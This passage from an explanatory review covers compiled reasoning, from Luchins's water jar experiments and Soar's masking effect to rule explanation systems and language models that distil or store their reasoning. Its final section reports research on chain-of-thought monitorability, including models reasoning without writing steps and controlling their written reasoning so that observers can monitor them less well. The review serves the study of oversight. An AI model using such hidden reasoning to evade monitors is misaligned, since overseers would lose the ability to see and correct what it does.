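| | 15, 39, 3 | 18 | 39 − 15 − 6 | 15 + 3 |
| Extinction problem | 28, 76, 3 | 25 | Fails (leaves 42) | 28 − 3 |
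| Second test pair | 18, 48, 4 | 22 | 48 − 18 − 8 | 18 + 4 |
| | 14, 36, 8 | 6 | 36 − 14 − 16 | 14 − 8 |

Luchins and Luchins (1996), in *Einstellungs-Effekte*, give the results for 79 college students from the 1942 study. The students used the long method in 82 per cent of their answers to the first test pair. Then 56 per cent of them failed the extinction problem, which only the short method solves. They still used the long method in 64 per cent of their answers to the second test pair. Luchins called this persistence Einstellung, a German word for a mental set.

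These figures describe people who already had the habit. The 79 students were those who had used the long method, B − A − 2C, on both of the last two practice problems, which also have other solutions. Luchins and Luchins selected 54 later students in the same way and found a weaker effect: 56 per cent used the long method on the first pair, 14 per cent failed the extinction problem, and 23 per cent used the long method on the second pair. They suggest several possible reasons, including that more of the later students were studying mathematics or engineering, that schools had come to rely less on drill, and that some students may have read about the experiment.

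To show that practice causes the effect, an experiment also needs people who have had none. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 undergraduates between 0 and 40 practice problems before the test:

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both of the first pair | Solved the extinction problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
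| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

Each group had only about 14 people, so the small rises and falls mean little, but the overall decline is clear, contrary to Luchins's belief that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. Practice also made people faster. Those who did only one practice problem took an average of 32 seconds on it, while those who did 40 took an average of 18 seconds on the last. But the training left most of the people who did 40 problems unable to solve an easy subtraction problem.

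A correctly compiled rule should not produce that last result. A correct chunk for the long method would test whether B − A − 2C gives the target. It would not match on the extinction problem, so the agent would reach an impasse and reason as it had before learning. The people who failed after 40 practice problems had more trouble returning to that reasoning.

### A closer hiding place

In *On Masking Effect*, Tambe and Rosenbloom (1993) studied the same kind of error in a Soar agent. They took the name from Clark and Holte, who had noticed that rules learned by explanation-based generalization could mask better answers that the original rules would have found.

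Their agent operates in Groundworld, a simulated two-dimensional world with walls that block both movement and sight. It has to reach a destination as quickly as possible while a second agent tries to catch it. Both can see only a limited distance. When they see each other, the second agent chases the first, which runs to hide behind a wall and plans a new route there.

In one scene, the evader uses its map to plan a path to a hiding place and learns rules from the plan. Later it meets the pursuer in a similar position, and the rules immediately send it to the corresponding hiding place, even though there is now a closer one. The evader still hides successfully, but it takes longer than it would have without the learned rules, because it would then have planned a path to the closer wall.

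By the manual's strict test, these rules are incorrect because the reasoning would now produce a different plan. Tambe and Rosenbloom describe them as overgeneral only with respect to quality, since the agent still achieves its goal. If the pursuer is close, acting on a mediocre plan immediately may be better than taking too long to find a good one.

A second scene shows how a rule comes to lack a condition it needs. The evader plans a long route across the map without knowing where the pursuer is. It picks the shortest route that stays away from the ends of walls, where the pursuer could ambush it, and stores the route as rules. On a later trip, it knows where the pursuer is from an earlier encounter and could plan a detour. But the stored rules still apply and lead the evader into the pursuer's path, so it loses time hiding and planning again. The original plan was reasonable only because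 the evader didn't know where the pursuer was, and the rules don't include that condition.

Clark and Holte's system was written in Prolog, a programming language that tries rules in order, so a programmer can show which answers are better by listing their rules first. Explanation-based generalization lost that information. Clark and Holte restored it by sorting the learned and original rules together by the quality of their answers, so that the first rule that applies always gives the best answer.

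This works when the order stays valid in every situation. But in Groundworld, how good a route is depends on where the pursuer is. To make the rule exact, the evader would have to work out every position from which the pursuer could intercept a long path, and add a condition to exclude each one. That would take a lot of reasoning, and the extra conditions could make the rule so slow to match that learning no longer saved time.

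The other standard remedy is to wait until a rule fails and then repair it. Tambe and Rosenbloom explain that existing methods of this kind start only when the agent detects a failure, such as a plan that it cannot complete. The evader that runs to the farther wall has no failure to detect, because it still manages to hide. To notice the mistake, it would have to compare its plan with the one it didn't make, and the purpose of the rule is to avoid making that plan. Learning from outright failure is also unattractive in Groundworld, where failure means capture.

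### Two filters

Tambe and Rosenbloom leave the rule alone and have the evader check its answer before acting on it. They first consider a simpler idea, switching off the stored route whenever the evader knows where the pursuer is. This takes only one extra condition, but it also switches off the route when the pursuer is too far away to matter, and it forces the evader to plan from scratch even in an emergency.

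They therefore turn the condition into a filter that the agent applies after the rule fires. If the evader knows where the pursuer is, it marks the stored route as doubtful. In an emergency it can ignore the mark. Otherwise it applies a second, more exact filter, simulating the route to see whether the pursuer, starting from its present position, would intercept the evader. The evader keeps the route if it passes and otherwise makes a new plan. It can learn from either outcome and skip the check in similar situations.

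For hiding, the first filter checks whether there is a wall in front of the evader. The second checks whether the wall is close and would hide the evader, which it would not if the pursuer were on the same side.

The second filter is affordable because it considers only the present situation. An exact rule would have had to cover every position the pursuer might ever take. Tambe and Rosenbloom measured the work in simulation cycles for five routes, from the longest to the shortest:

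| Route | Make a new plan | Verify a good plan | Reject a bad plan | Second filter pays if the first is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | 30 | 11 | 96% of the time |
| 2 | 276 | 38 | 11 | 95% |
| 3 | 234 | 35 | 6 | 97% |
| 4 | 176 | 26 | 8 | 95% |
| 5 | 83 | 16 | – | – |

Rejecting a bad plan takes less time than verifying a good one. The last row is incomplete because, on such a short route, a pursuer that could intercept the evader is already in sight, so the evader stops planning its route and hides.

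The final column follows from a simple comparison. Let D be the work of making a new plan, S the work of verifying a good one, and F the work of rejecting a bad one. Let a be the accuracy of the first filter, meaning the fraction of its warnings that are right. Without the second filter, every warning leads to a new plan and takes D cycles. With it, a correct warning takes F + D cycles and a false alarm takes only S. The second filter therefore pays if

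a(F + D) + (1 − a)S < D,

which is the same as

a < (D − S)/(D − S + F).

On the longest route, this gives 310/321, or about 96 per cent. The first filter was right only about 44 per cent of the time there, and about 28 per cent on the shortest. At 44 per cent accuracy, a warning takes about 171 cycles on average with both filters and 340 with only the first. If every warning were correct, the second filter would add only 11 cycles.

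Hiding involves less planning, so there is less to save. A new plan takes 14 cycles and either kind of check takes 3. The second filter saves cycles only if the first filter's accuracy is below a certain limit, which the paper gives as 73 per cent, although its own formula gives 79. Tambe and Rosenbloom estimated the actual accuracy at about 25 per cent, so the second filter saves cycles under either limit.

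These results make a good case for adding the second filter once the first is in place. They are weaker evidence of how well the two filters together correct the masking effect, because they measure the work of checking and planning but not how much sooner the evader reached its destination. They also leave out cases where the first filter gives no warning. If a stored route has become poor for a reason other than the pursuer's position, the first filter will not detect it, and the agent never applies the second.

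An agent therefore needs a first filter that suits each kind of plan. Tambe and Rosenbloom suggest basing it on the assumptions behind the original plan, such as that the pursuer's position is unknown, or on any conspicuous object or event that could indicate a better option, such as a large wall nearby. They had no general way to predict how accurate such a filter would be. They also considered checking for a missed better route only after the pursuer had intercepted the evader. That would prevent needless checks, but the agent would learn about the mistake too late to avoid it.

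### Loss of speed and loss of quality

The masking effect resembles the utility problem, in that learning leaves the system worse off, but the loss is in the quality of its answers instead of its speed. Holder had grouped slow control rules and overfitted decision trees together as one general utility problem. Tambe and Rosenbloom separate them by what the system loses and by whether it learned anything that did not already follow from its knowledge:

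| | Loses speed | Loses quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Compiles what it already knew** (symbol-level learning) | Slowdown in explanation-based learning | Masking effect |
| **Learns something new** (knowledge-level learning) | Average growth effect | Overfitting |

The columns are more useful than Holder's single category because a remedy for one kind of loss may do nothing for the other. Rete/UL would have found the evader's stored plan faster, but the plan would have been just as poor. The filters improve the plan but use some of the time that learning saved.

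The rows are less clear-cut. Tambe and Rosenbloom place the average growth effect under knowledge-level learning, but many of the rules that slowed Doorenbos's agents were compiled from what they already knew. A large number of rules can slow a matcher whether or not they were compiled from existing knowledge.

The masking effect is also an awkward case for Dietterich's account of symbol-level learning, on which compilation changes an agent's speed but not its knowledge. The evader still has the map and planning rules it needs to work out which wall is closer, so a description of its knowledge would be the same as before. Yet it runs to the wrong wall, because the learned rule selects a wall before the planning rules can be applied.

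## Explaining an agent whose reasoning has been compiled

A developer who wants to know why the evader ran past a close wall to a farther one can print the rule that sent it there, but the rule contains only conditions and an action, not the comparison of walls that originally showed this choice was best. Researchers had the same difficulty in the 1970s with medical programs, whose rules people had written by hand.

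### MYCIN and the tetracycline rule

MYCIN, a program built at Stanford in the 1970s, diagnosed infections and recommended drugs. It could also explain its questions. If it asked whether a patient was a compromised host (someone with weakened defences against infection), the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply, which would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. Typing WHY again displayed the next rule up, about whether the patient had received steroids, and a third WHY led to the goal of identifying the organism causing the infection.

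Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes his attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule is not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under eight. The drug accumulates in growing bones and blackens the child's permanent teeth, but MYCIN does not contain this reason, so a student could not reach it by typing WHY, however many times they tried. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he had puzzled over the rule since 1975, because he understood every word of it but could not see why it was correct.

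People often called such rules compiled knowledge, but Clancey accepted the description only in part, because the doctors who wrote them had not worked through a chain of reasoning and then shortened it. When he asked doctors to justify rules they followed, they often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. The rules leave out the intermediate steps because those steps stay the same from one patient to the next. Unlike Soar, which derives its chunks from its own reasoning, MYCIN had no derivation to look up.

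The missing reason matters when a case is unusual. A doctor who knows the rule exists to prevent black teeth can deliberately break it when the infection might kill the child, but MYCIN had no basis for making that exception.

Some of the missing information was about strategy. One rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism, so that the doctor isn't asked whether a small child is an alcoholic. Nothing in the rule distinguishes this screening condition from the medical ones. MYCIN also tried the rules for each goal in the order people had entered them, so a rule's number was often the only reason its question came first.

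Adding the reasons is hard because a causal explanation has no natural stopping point. The tetracycline chain, for example, soon leads into the chemistry of bonding. Clancey suggests that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches a pattern they already know, such as a drug having an undesirable effect on the body. He also points out that a helpful justification can be false. Medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by imagining that the bacteria eat the glucose, long after biologists had discredited the idea. A plausible reason for a rule is therefore weak evidence of why the rule works or why anyone adopted it.

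### A program that keeps its own derivation

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares programs like MYCIN to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His example was a program that gave advice on digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous in excess. The program reduced the dose for patients with high blood calcium. If a doctor asked why it needed the calcium level, it replied that it was beginning therapy, which involved checking sensitivities, and was now checking the one due to calcium. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and junior doctors wanted more than this. When one asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

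In an earlier paper, *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout describes the missing reasoning as "compiled out". A human programmer had done it, and the code contained only the outcome. His solution was to have another program, the Writer, produce the adviser and keep a record of how it did so. The Writer starts from two bodies of knowledge:

- **A domain model**, which contains causal facts. High calcium, low potassium and too much digitalis all make it more likely that the wrong part of the heart will set its rhythm, which can lead to a dangerous disturbance.
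- **Domain principles**, which describe how to do things in general terms. One principle covers anticipating a drug's toxicity: look for any finding that causes a danger the drug also causes, and reduce the dose if the patient has it.

The Writer matches this principle against the model, finds high calcium and low potassium, and creates a procedure for each. It keeps breaking goals into smaller ones until only basic operations such as addition remain. This produces a tree with "administer digitalis" at the top and the finished program at the bottom. When a doctor asks about potassium, XPLAIN finds the current step in the tree, looks up the principle that put it there, and explains the shared effect on the heart's rhythm.

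Writing out the reasons also exposed a mistake. The old adviser assumed that myxedema, a thyroid condition, made patients more sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema did not fit the principle, and when Swartout went back to the medical literature, he found that it instead slows the removal of the drug from the body.

The drawback is that somebody has to encode the model and the principles, which the adviser does not need in order to run. Swartout considered working backwards from a finished program to its reasons instead, but argued that this would require much the same knowledge and be less certain, because the same code might have more than one interpretation. XPLAIN also cannot explain more than its model contains. It can report that calcium affects the heart's rhythm, but not how, unless someone adds that to the model.

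### Debrief

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a system that let simulated fighter pilots explain their decisions without needing a record of the original reasoning. Johnson built it for TacAir-Soar, a Soar agent that flew missions in a battlefield simulator. After a mission, a user could select a statement from the agent's summary, such as "I started using my weapons", and ask for the reasons.

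Johnson looked for the facts without which the agent would have decided differently, rather than listing the rules that fired. A typical mission involved more than 6,000 firings, and such lists are full of programming details. Debrief finds the facts a decision depended on in three stages.

It first recalls the situation. During the mission, it records every decision of a type the developer has marked as explainable, along with the facts that have changed since the previous such decision. It stores these records as chunks, several hundred per mission. To reconstruct a situation later, it proposes possible values for each fact, and the chunks fire to select the values that held at the time.

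Next it replays the decision. It puts a copy of the situation in a substate with no connection to the flight simulator and lets the agent's ordinary rules run, to confirm that they lead to the same choice.

Finally, Debrief removes facts one at a time and reruns the replay. If the agent now chooses something else, the missing fact mattered. When that fact refers to an object, such as the enemy aircraft, Debrief tests the object's properties in the same way. It also records what the agent would have done instead. In the weapons example, the agent might have flown towards the enemy to close the distance.

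The first replay of the weapons decision produces a chunk that is almost an explanation. It applies if the main threat is an aircraft that the agent has contact with and knows to be hostile, the rules of engagement allow an attack, and the agent has chosen its approach. But Debrief runs inside Soar, and a Soar agent cannot read its own production memory. According to Johnson, this limitation is deliberate and reflects people's difficulty in introspecting on their own memory processes, an example of which may be that they lose the ability to describe skills they have practised. Laird explains that an agent can access this kind of memory only by carrying out the action that a matching rule recommends.

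Debrief gets around this by checking whether the chunk still fires. If Debrief removes a fact that the chunk does not test, the chunk still matches and immediately indicates that the agent would make the same choice, so there is no impasse and no need for another simulation. If it removes a fact that the chunk does test, the chunk fails to match and Debrief has to run the simulation. Almost every simulation therefore uncovers a fact that mattered. The weapons decision took seven simulations, two to establish that the enemy aircraft was relevant and five to identify which of its properties were.

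These chunks also let Debrief explain similar decisions later without replaying them. This saves time, but the explanation is then itself compiled. If a programmer changed the agent's tactics between missions, an old chunk could supply reasons that no longer applied.

Debrief can also miss that a decision depended on something being absent, because chunking cannot always trace absences. Programmers can avoid this by having the agent explicitly record that a value is unknown. They must also list in advance the facts Debrief should store, and a fact left off the list can never appear in an explanation. Because Debrief removes facts one at a time, it can overlook two facts when either would have been enough. If two independent reports each identified an aircraft as hostile, and Debrief restored one before removing the other, the decision would never change and neither report would seem to matter.

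Johnson tried Debrief with fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve. They found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the agent's behaviour and building confidence in it. They also kept asking about the reasons for beliefs that the explanations mentioned, such as the belief that it was allowed to attack, so he added a way to explain those too. The pilots' response is good evidence that the explanations were useful, but weaker evidence that they were complete, since a pilot could not easily notice a reason that Debrief had missed.

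### Soar's explainer

Unlike the agent, a developer can read the agent's rules directly. Soar can print any chunk, and its explainer can show how the chunk arose. The Soar manual demonstrates this with a chunk from an agent that moves blocks using a gripper. The chunk has 14 conditions and 2 actions. In ordinary language, it applies when the agent has decided to pick up a block, the block is clear, and the gripper is raised, empty and above something else. It then commands the gripper to move to the block. Several of the 14 conditions mainly locate things, such as the part of working memory that holds motor commands.

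The chunk summarizes five rule firings, which the explainer lists:

1. One rule linked the substate to the agent's top-level state.
2. Another gave the substate the name of the operator, "pick-up".
3. A third recorded which block the agent wanted to move.
4. A fourth proposed moving the gripper above that block.
5. The last sent the command.

For each firing, the user can see which conditions tested facts outside the substate and which earlier firing supplied the others. They can also switch from the variables to the actual values, so that "some block" becomes block B3. These details can help explain why a chunk has a particular condition. For example, this chunk requires the gripper to be above something other than the block because, in the fourth firing, the agent proposes moving the gripper above the block only if it is not already there. One known cause of overgeneral rules is reasoning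 that relies on the absence of a fact in the substate. A page of statistics reports whether this happened, and in this case it did not.

All of this is available only if Soar was recording when it learned the chunk. Soar's *explain* command reference lists recording all rules as off by default, but a user can turn it on or select particular rules by name. The manual describes recording everything as efficient enough to do often while debugging.

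Even a full record leaves out some of the reasoning. It lists only the firings that backtracing found, and backtracing also determines the chunk's conditions. In the case of the robot that takes the stairs because the fire alarm is ringing, Soar's usual settings would leave the alarm rule out of the list for the same reason that the alarm is missing from the chunk. Soar can also draw a graph of all the firings in a substate, which should include the alarm rule, but the developer would have to recognize its importance. The explainer also can't trace a chunk further back than the rules that a programmer wrote, so if one of those were the tetracycline rule, its record would not include the concern about teeth.

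### Does compilation make an agent harder to inspect?

Compiling an agent's reasoning could leave an investigator with no way to find out why the agent acted as it did. No reasoning takes place when a compiled rule fires, the rule contains conditions but not reasons, and the system may not have kept the derivation.

No reasoning takes place, at least for the part of the decision that the rule covers. When the block-moving chunk fires, the five earlier firings do not happen again in some hidden form, whereas a language model may still be reasoning when it writes no steps down. But this only means that an investigator cannot learn the reasons by watching. Watching an uncompiled agent has limits too, because a trace of thousands of firings is hard to interpret and ends in rules whose own reasons may be nowhere in the system. Some steps are therefore hidden from an observer even before compilation,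 which adds more.

A rule states its conditions but not the reasons for them. The conditions are still informative because they show which facts the rule depends on, which is often what an investigator wants to know. Debrief needed seven simulations to work out roughly what a developer could have read in one chunk. But a rule doesn't record how its conditions lead to its conclusion. The rule for stacking boxes on end tables contains the number 5, but not the fact that 5 is the assumed weight of an end table. If someone corrected that weight in the domain theory, nothing in the rule would show that it was out of date.

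The designer decides whether a system keeps the derivations of its rules. XPLAIN always keeps them, and Soar keeps them on request. A system with a good record of its derivations can supply the reasons that its rules leave out.

An investigator therefore has up to three options, each with a drawback. The easiest is to read the rule. This works for a developer but not for a Soar agent that has to explain itself, and it becomes laborious when an agent has learned 100,000 rules. Reading is also a poor way to find a missing condition. For example, the rule that sends the robot to the stairs looks sensible to anyone who does not know about the alarm.

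Storing the derivation helps with that, except where the system's trace has gaps. The system has to start recording before it learns a rule, so it uses time and memory on every rule, including the many that nobody will ever ask about. If a chunk came from reasoning that used earlier chunks, the investigator needs their records as well. A derivation shows why the system made a rule, but that may no longer be a good reason to follow it. A record of the library agent's reasoning would still show the old closing time, but a developer could compare it with the current one.

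The remaining option is to suppress the rule and let the agent reason again, as in the Soar manual's test of whether a chunk is correct. The intermediate steps can then reappear, even if nobody recorded the derivation, provided that the system still has the knowledge it originally reasoned from. Debrief, by contrast, leaves the agent's learned rules in place when it replays a decision. A similar replay of the tetracycline decision would show that the child's age mattered, but not why.

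This takes at least as much time as the rule was meant to save. The investigator has to reconstruct the situation, keep the agent from acting on the real world, and suppress any other learned rules that would supply the answer or skip part of the reasoning. The result can also be hard to interpret. If the agent reaches a different answer, the rule may be overgeneral, or the agent may have made a different random choice or learned something new. If it reaches the same answer, it may have used different reasoning.

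If people expect to question an agent later, storing its derivations is safer than rerunning its reasoning, because a rerun shows how the agent would reason now, which may differ from how it reasoned when it made the rule. A rerun is better for deciding whether to keep the rule, since it tests the rule against what the agent currently knows.

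## Language models that learn to skip or store their reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a short piece of text) at a time. It has no production rules. When it deliberates, it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer, and each step takes time and computing power. Researchers have compiled this written reasoning both by training models to answer without writing the steps and by having models save useful procedures as text to reread later.

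### Training on conclusions alone

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, trained a model on its own answers. The model first answered each question several times by a slow method that involved writing intermediate text. The researchers kept the majority answer to each question, and discarded the intermediate text and any questions without a majority answer. They then trained the same model to produce the remaining answers directly from the questions. They call this compilation, by analogy with a driver who no longer has to think about a familiar route.

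One task was to join the last letters of two words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". Llama-2-70B-chat got 30 per cent right when it answered directly and 44.5 per cent when it first rephrased the question. After training on its own majority answers to at most 200 questions, it got 98 per cent right without rephrasing.

A correct chunk could never improve on the reasoning it came from like this. Part of the improvement came from the vote, which removed many wrong answers. Without the vote, the trained model scored 87.5 per cent. Practice at the task also helped. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, its score rose from 30 to 69.5 per cent, so more than half of the total gain did not depend on the slow method.

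The method also worked for judging which of two chatbot replies is better. The slow procedure lists criteria, scores the replies on each one and merges the scores, which takes five to six times as much computation as a direct verdict. Yu and colleagues ran it with the replies in both orders and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same. The trained model used four tokens per verdict and agreed with human experts more often than the slow procedure did in all eight categories of a standard test. On mathematics questions, it agreed 77 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the slow procedure.

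The method failed on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. Training on 7,461 answers that the model had reached by written reasoning produced poor results under every setting. Only 57 per cent of those answers were correct, which probably hurt the results, but Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to the kind of reasoning that the problems require.

### Removing the steps a few at a time

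Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained a model on written reasoning steps and gradually removed them. In their example, 12 × 34, the model first learns to write the partial products, 48 and 360, before the answer, 408. The researchers then delete the first token of the working and train the model to produce the rest. They keep removing tokens until the model goes directly from the question to the answer.

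GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with 99 per cent accuracy. It was 11 times as fast as a version that wrote out its working. A version trained without working got none of these problems right, and only 29 per cent of those with four-digit numbers.

The results on GSM8K were less impressive:

| Model | Writes its steps | Steps removed gradually | Trained without steps |
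|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 35% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 51% | 38% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 31% | 28% |

The difference between the last two columns shows that most of these models learned something from the steps that still helped when they no longer wrote them out. Phi-3, the exception, was the best of the four with written steps but kept almost none of that advantage without them.

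Training was also fragile. Of two runs that differed only in their random starting point, one learned nine-digit multiplication and the other failed. Removing 16 reasoning tokens instead of eight at each pass through the data prevented a model from learning seven-digit multiplication. A model can still gain speed if it learns to work without writing out only some of the steps. On eleven-digit multiplication, for example, GPT-2 Small got over 70 per cent of answers right and ran four times as fast as when it wrote out every step.

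This reverses the balance in Soar, where a chunk takes little work to make but continuing work to match. The working for a nine-digit product is 246 tokens long, so at eight tokens per pass GPT-2 Small needed about 31 passes through 808,000 examples. Afterwards, it answered at the same speed as a model that had learned nothing, because a network of this kind does the same amount of computation per token whatever its training. No matching time accumulates, so the utility problem cannot arise in the form that Minton measured, although such a model may lose accuracy.

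Later methods keep the intermediate steps but represent them as lists of numbers instead of words. They differ in what they check during training. According to *SIM-CoT* (2025), Coconut checks only the final answer, while CODI compares the whole course of the reasoning with a written version. SIM-CoT's own method checks each step separately, and the paper reports that this makes training more stable.

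The failure that Yu and colleagues reported on mathematics also depends on the model. In *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues compared ordinary language models with large reasoning models, which developers train specifically to reason at length. They found that reasoning models could distil their own reasoning and solve hard problems with almost as little computation as answering directly, while still performing better than ordinary models. The performance of ordinary models collapsed when they had to rely on their own reasoning. Yu and colleagues' 2024 result is therefore poor evidence of what current models can learn to do without writing out their reasoning.

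### Saving procedures as text

A model can also leave its parameters alone and write itself notes. Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Reuse*, observed that reasoning models often derive the same formula again for each new problem. They had a model build a handbook of what they call behaviours, each consisting of a name and a one-line instruction. The model makes these in three steps:

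1. It solves a problem with written reasoning.
2. It criticizes the solution, looking for mistakes and for general techniques that would have shortened it.
3. It turns the criticism into new entries for the handbook.

One entry concerns the inclusion–exclusion principle. When the model was finding the probability that the product of two dice is a multiple of 5, it counted six outcomes with a 5 on the first die and six with a 5 on the second. It then recalled the entry by name and subtracted the outcome it had counted twice, two 5s, which left 11 of the 36 possible outcomes.

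With relevant entries in its prompt, the model generated up to 46 per cent fewer tokens and was about as accurate as before, or slightly better. That figure excludes the tokens that the entries add to the prompt. Didolkar and colleagues point out, however, that models process input tokens faster than they generate output tokens, that many providers charge less for input, and that a system can process the entries once and reuse the result.

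Stored procedures do not always save effort. In another experiment, the model extracted behaviours from 16 short attempts at a competition problem and then tried the same problem again. It scored up to 10 per cent higher than when it revised an earlier attempt, but it wrote more. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the revision used only one attempt, while the behaviours came from 16.

Didolkar and colleagues also moved the handbook into a model's parameters by having a teacher model solve problems with access to the handbook, then training other models on its solutions. Even without access to the handbook, those models did better on competition problems than models trained on ordinary solutions. The two sets of training solutions were about equally accurate, at 44.4 and 42.7 per cent, so better answers in the training data do not explain the difference. Unlike the models that Yu and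 colleagues trained, these still wrote out their reasoning, but more briefly.

### When the handbook grows

Whether the utility problem returns depends largely on how the system picks handbook entries. Didolkar and colleagues used two methods. For MATH, a collection of problems sorted into seven subjects, they gave the model every entry for the question's subject. The handbook had 785 entries, and each algebra question came with 113 of them. A handbook ten times as large would put over 1,100 entries into the same prompt. The computation needed to use the handbook would grow in proportion to what the model had learned, as it did when PRODIGY tested its rules one after another.

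The handbook for competition problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination had 1,457 entries, which the model had extracted from 60 problems. A program compared each question with every entry and gave the model the 40 most similar, so the model would not have to read more if the handbook grew. But in a handbook a hundred times larger, a useful entry would be more likely to be left out of those 40, so growth would make the help worse rather than slow the model down. Didolkar and colleagues expect the search to stay fast, but leave open whether the approach works with a large library that covers many subjects.

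The program searches the handbook only once per question, like the planners that Francis and Ram found more resistant to the utility problem. But the model then cannot look anything up partway through, when its reasoning may have revealed what kind of problem it is solving. Didolkar and colleagues would like it to retrieve entries as it reasons, which would make the handbook more useful but bring back the work of searching at every step.

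A long prompt may also make a model's answers worse. In *The Root Theorem of Context Engineering*, Odriozola Schick (2026) proposes that response quality falls by a fixed fraction for every 100,000 tokens of accumulated text, and estimates that fraction at 1 to 2 per cent from about 60 working sessions. If each handbook entry took 30 tokens, 1,100 of them would lower quality by less than 1 per cent. The estimate is based on one person's experience with one kind of system, and Odriozola Schick expects the real decline to be gentle at first and then steep. The estimate therefore gives little reason to think a handbook of this size would do harm, but it doesn't show how large a handbook would have to be before it did.

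### How far the comparison with chunking holds

Yu and colleagues compare their method with human habits, and Didolkar and colleagues compare theirs with human memory for procedures. Odriozola Schick makes a direct comparison with Soar, describing chunking as a form of compression, and treats ACT-R in the same way. Odriozola Schick argues that any system with limited memory must develop such mechanisms if it has to keep working across sessions.

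The argument relies on Soar, ACT-R and language-model memory having arrived at similar designs independently. But Soar and ACT-R are both production systems whose designers drew on human psychology, so their similarity is weak evidence that the design is necessary. The word "compression" also covers two different methods. Someone who shortens a memory file keeps what seems important, while Soar traces which facts a result depended on and keeps those, even if they look trivial.

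| | Soar chunk | Model trained on its conclusions | Handbook entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Made from** | The facts and rules behind one result | Many questions and answers, sometimes with steps | The model's criticism of a solution |
| **Applies when** | Its conditions match | No stated conditions | A search finds it and the model chooses to use it |
| **Reason to trust it** | It follows from the original reasoning, with known exceptions | Repeated attempts agreed, or the training answers were correct | The model approved of it |
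| **Readable form** | Conditions and an action | None | A name and an instruction |

The lack of an explanation step matters most for generalization. Soar can drop a block's colour from a chunk after one example, because no rule in the trace used it. Yu and colleagues achieved something similar with questions that contained a user's irrelevant opinion. The slow method rewrote each question without the opinion and then answered it, and the trained model learned to disregard opinions by itself. But it learned this from over 6,000 questions, and the result doesn't indicate which other irrelevant details it would disregard.

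A model trained in this way has no conditions to match. A Soar agent falls back on reasoning when no chunk matches, but the trained model answers in the same way whether or not the question resembles its training. Its developers can have it write out its reasoning on difficult questions, but they need a way to recognize those questions.

None of these methods has a test of correctness like the Soar manual's. Agreement between repeated attempts catches accidental errors but not those the model makes every time. For the MATH handbook, Didolkar and colleagues used all the model's solutions, including the wrong ones. Criticism of a wrong solution can still yield good advice, and a false entry does less damage than a false chunk because the model can read it and disregard it. An entry that works adequately could produce a masking effect if the model follows it instead of looking for a shorter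 method.

Someone inspecting the system can read a handbook about as easily as a set of chunks, and its entries are in ordinary English. However, an entry in the prompt is only advice and may not have influenced the answer, whereas a chunk that fires has a definite effect. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their models lose their readable steps altogether. The deleted steps are also not a reliable guide to what such a model does instead. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, far fewer than the number of steps in a written nine-digit multiplication, so it cannot be performing the same steps one per layer.

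### Unwritten reasoning from other causes

A model may solve a problem without writing anything down even if it has had none of this training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how several stages of development affect monitorability, meaning how well an observer can identify what a model is doing, such as whether it will cause harm. The researchers measured how well a model solves problems without written reasoning and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. Both abilities make written reasoning less useful to an observer.

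Models became better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning when the base model, before any further training, became better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture also helped. Control over the written reasoning could increase with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and with training on text that other models had produced. OpenAI calls the measures of both abilities imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

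*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A plausible reason is that ordinary text often omits steps, so a model sometimes has to work out the next line of a solution to predict it. Still, a correlation between models cannot by itself separate the effect of better prediction from that of everything else that improved at the same time. The post also names architecture as an influence and cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its data through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token.

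Training a model to shorten its written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes experiments on this case and two others in which models' reasoning had become less informative. Rewarding the models for reasoning that carried more information about their eventual output improved monitorability in every case, so at least some of what compression removes can be recovered.

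Distillation, better prediction, a new architecture and compression can therefore all leave an observer with less reasoning to read, but the remedy may depend on the cause. A developer can choose not to train a model on conclusions alone, but avoiding the effect of better prediction would mean giving up an improvement that developers want for other reasons.

Losing the written reasoning makes a model much harder to monitor. In a separate evaluation, OpenAI found that a monitor that sees only a model's actions and final outputs does far worse than one that reads its written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey gives this as a reason to develop methods that inspect a model's activations, the lists of numbers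 it computes between reading its input and producing its output.

### Translating activations into text

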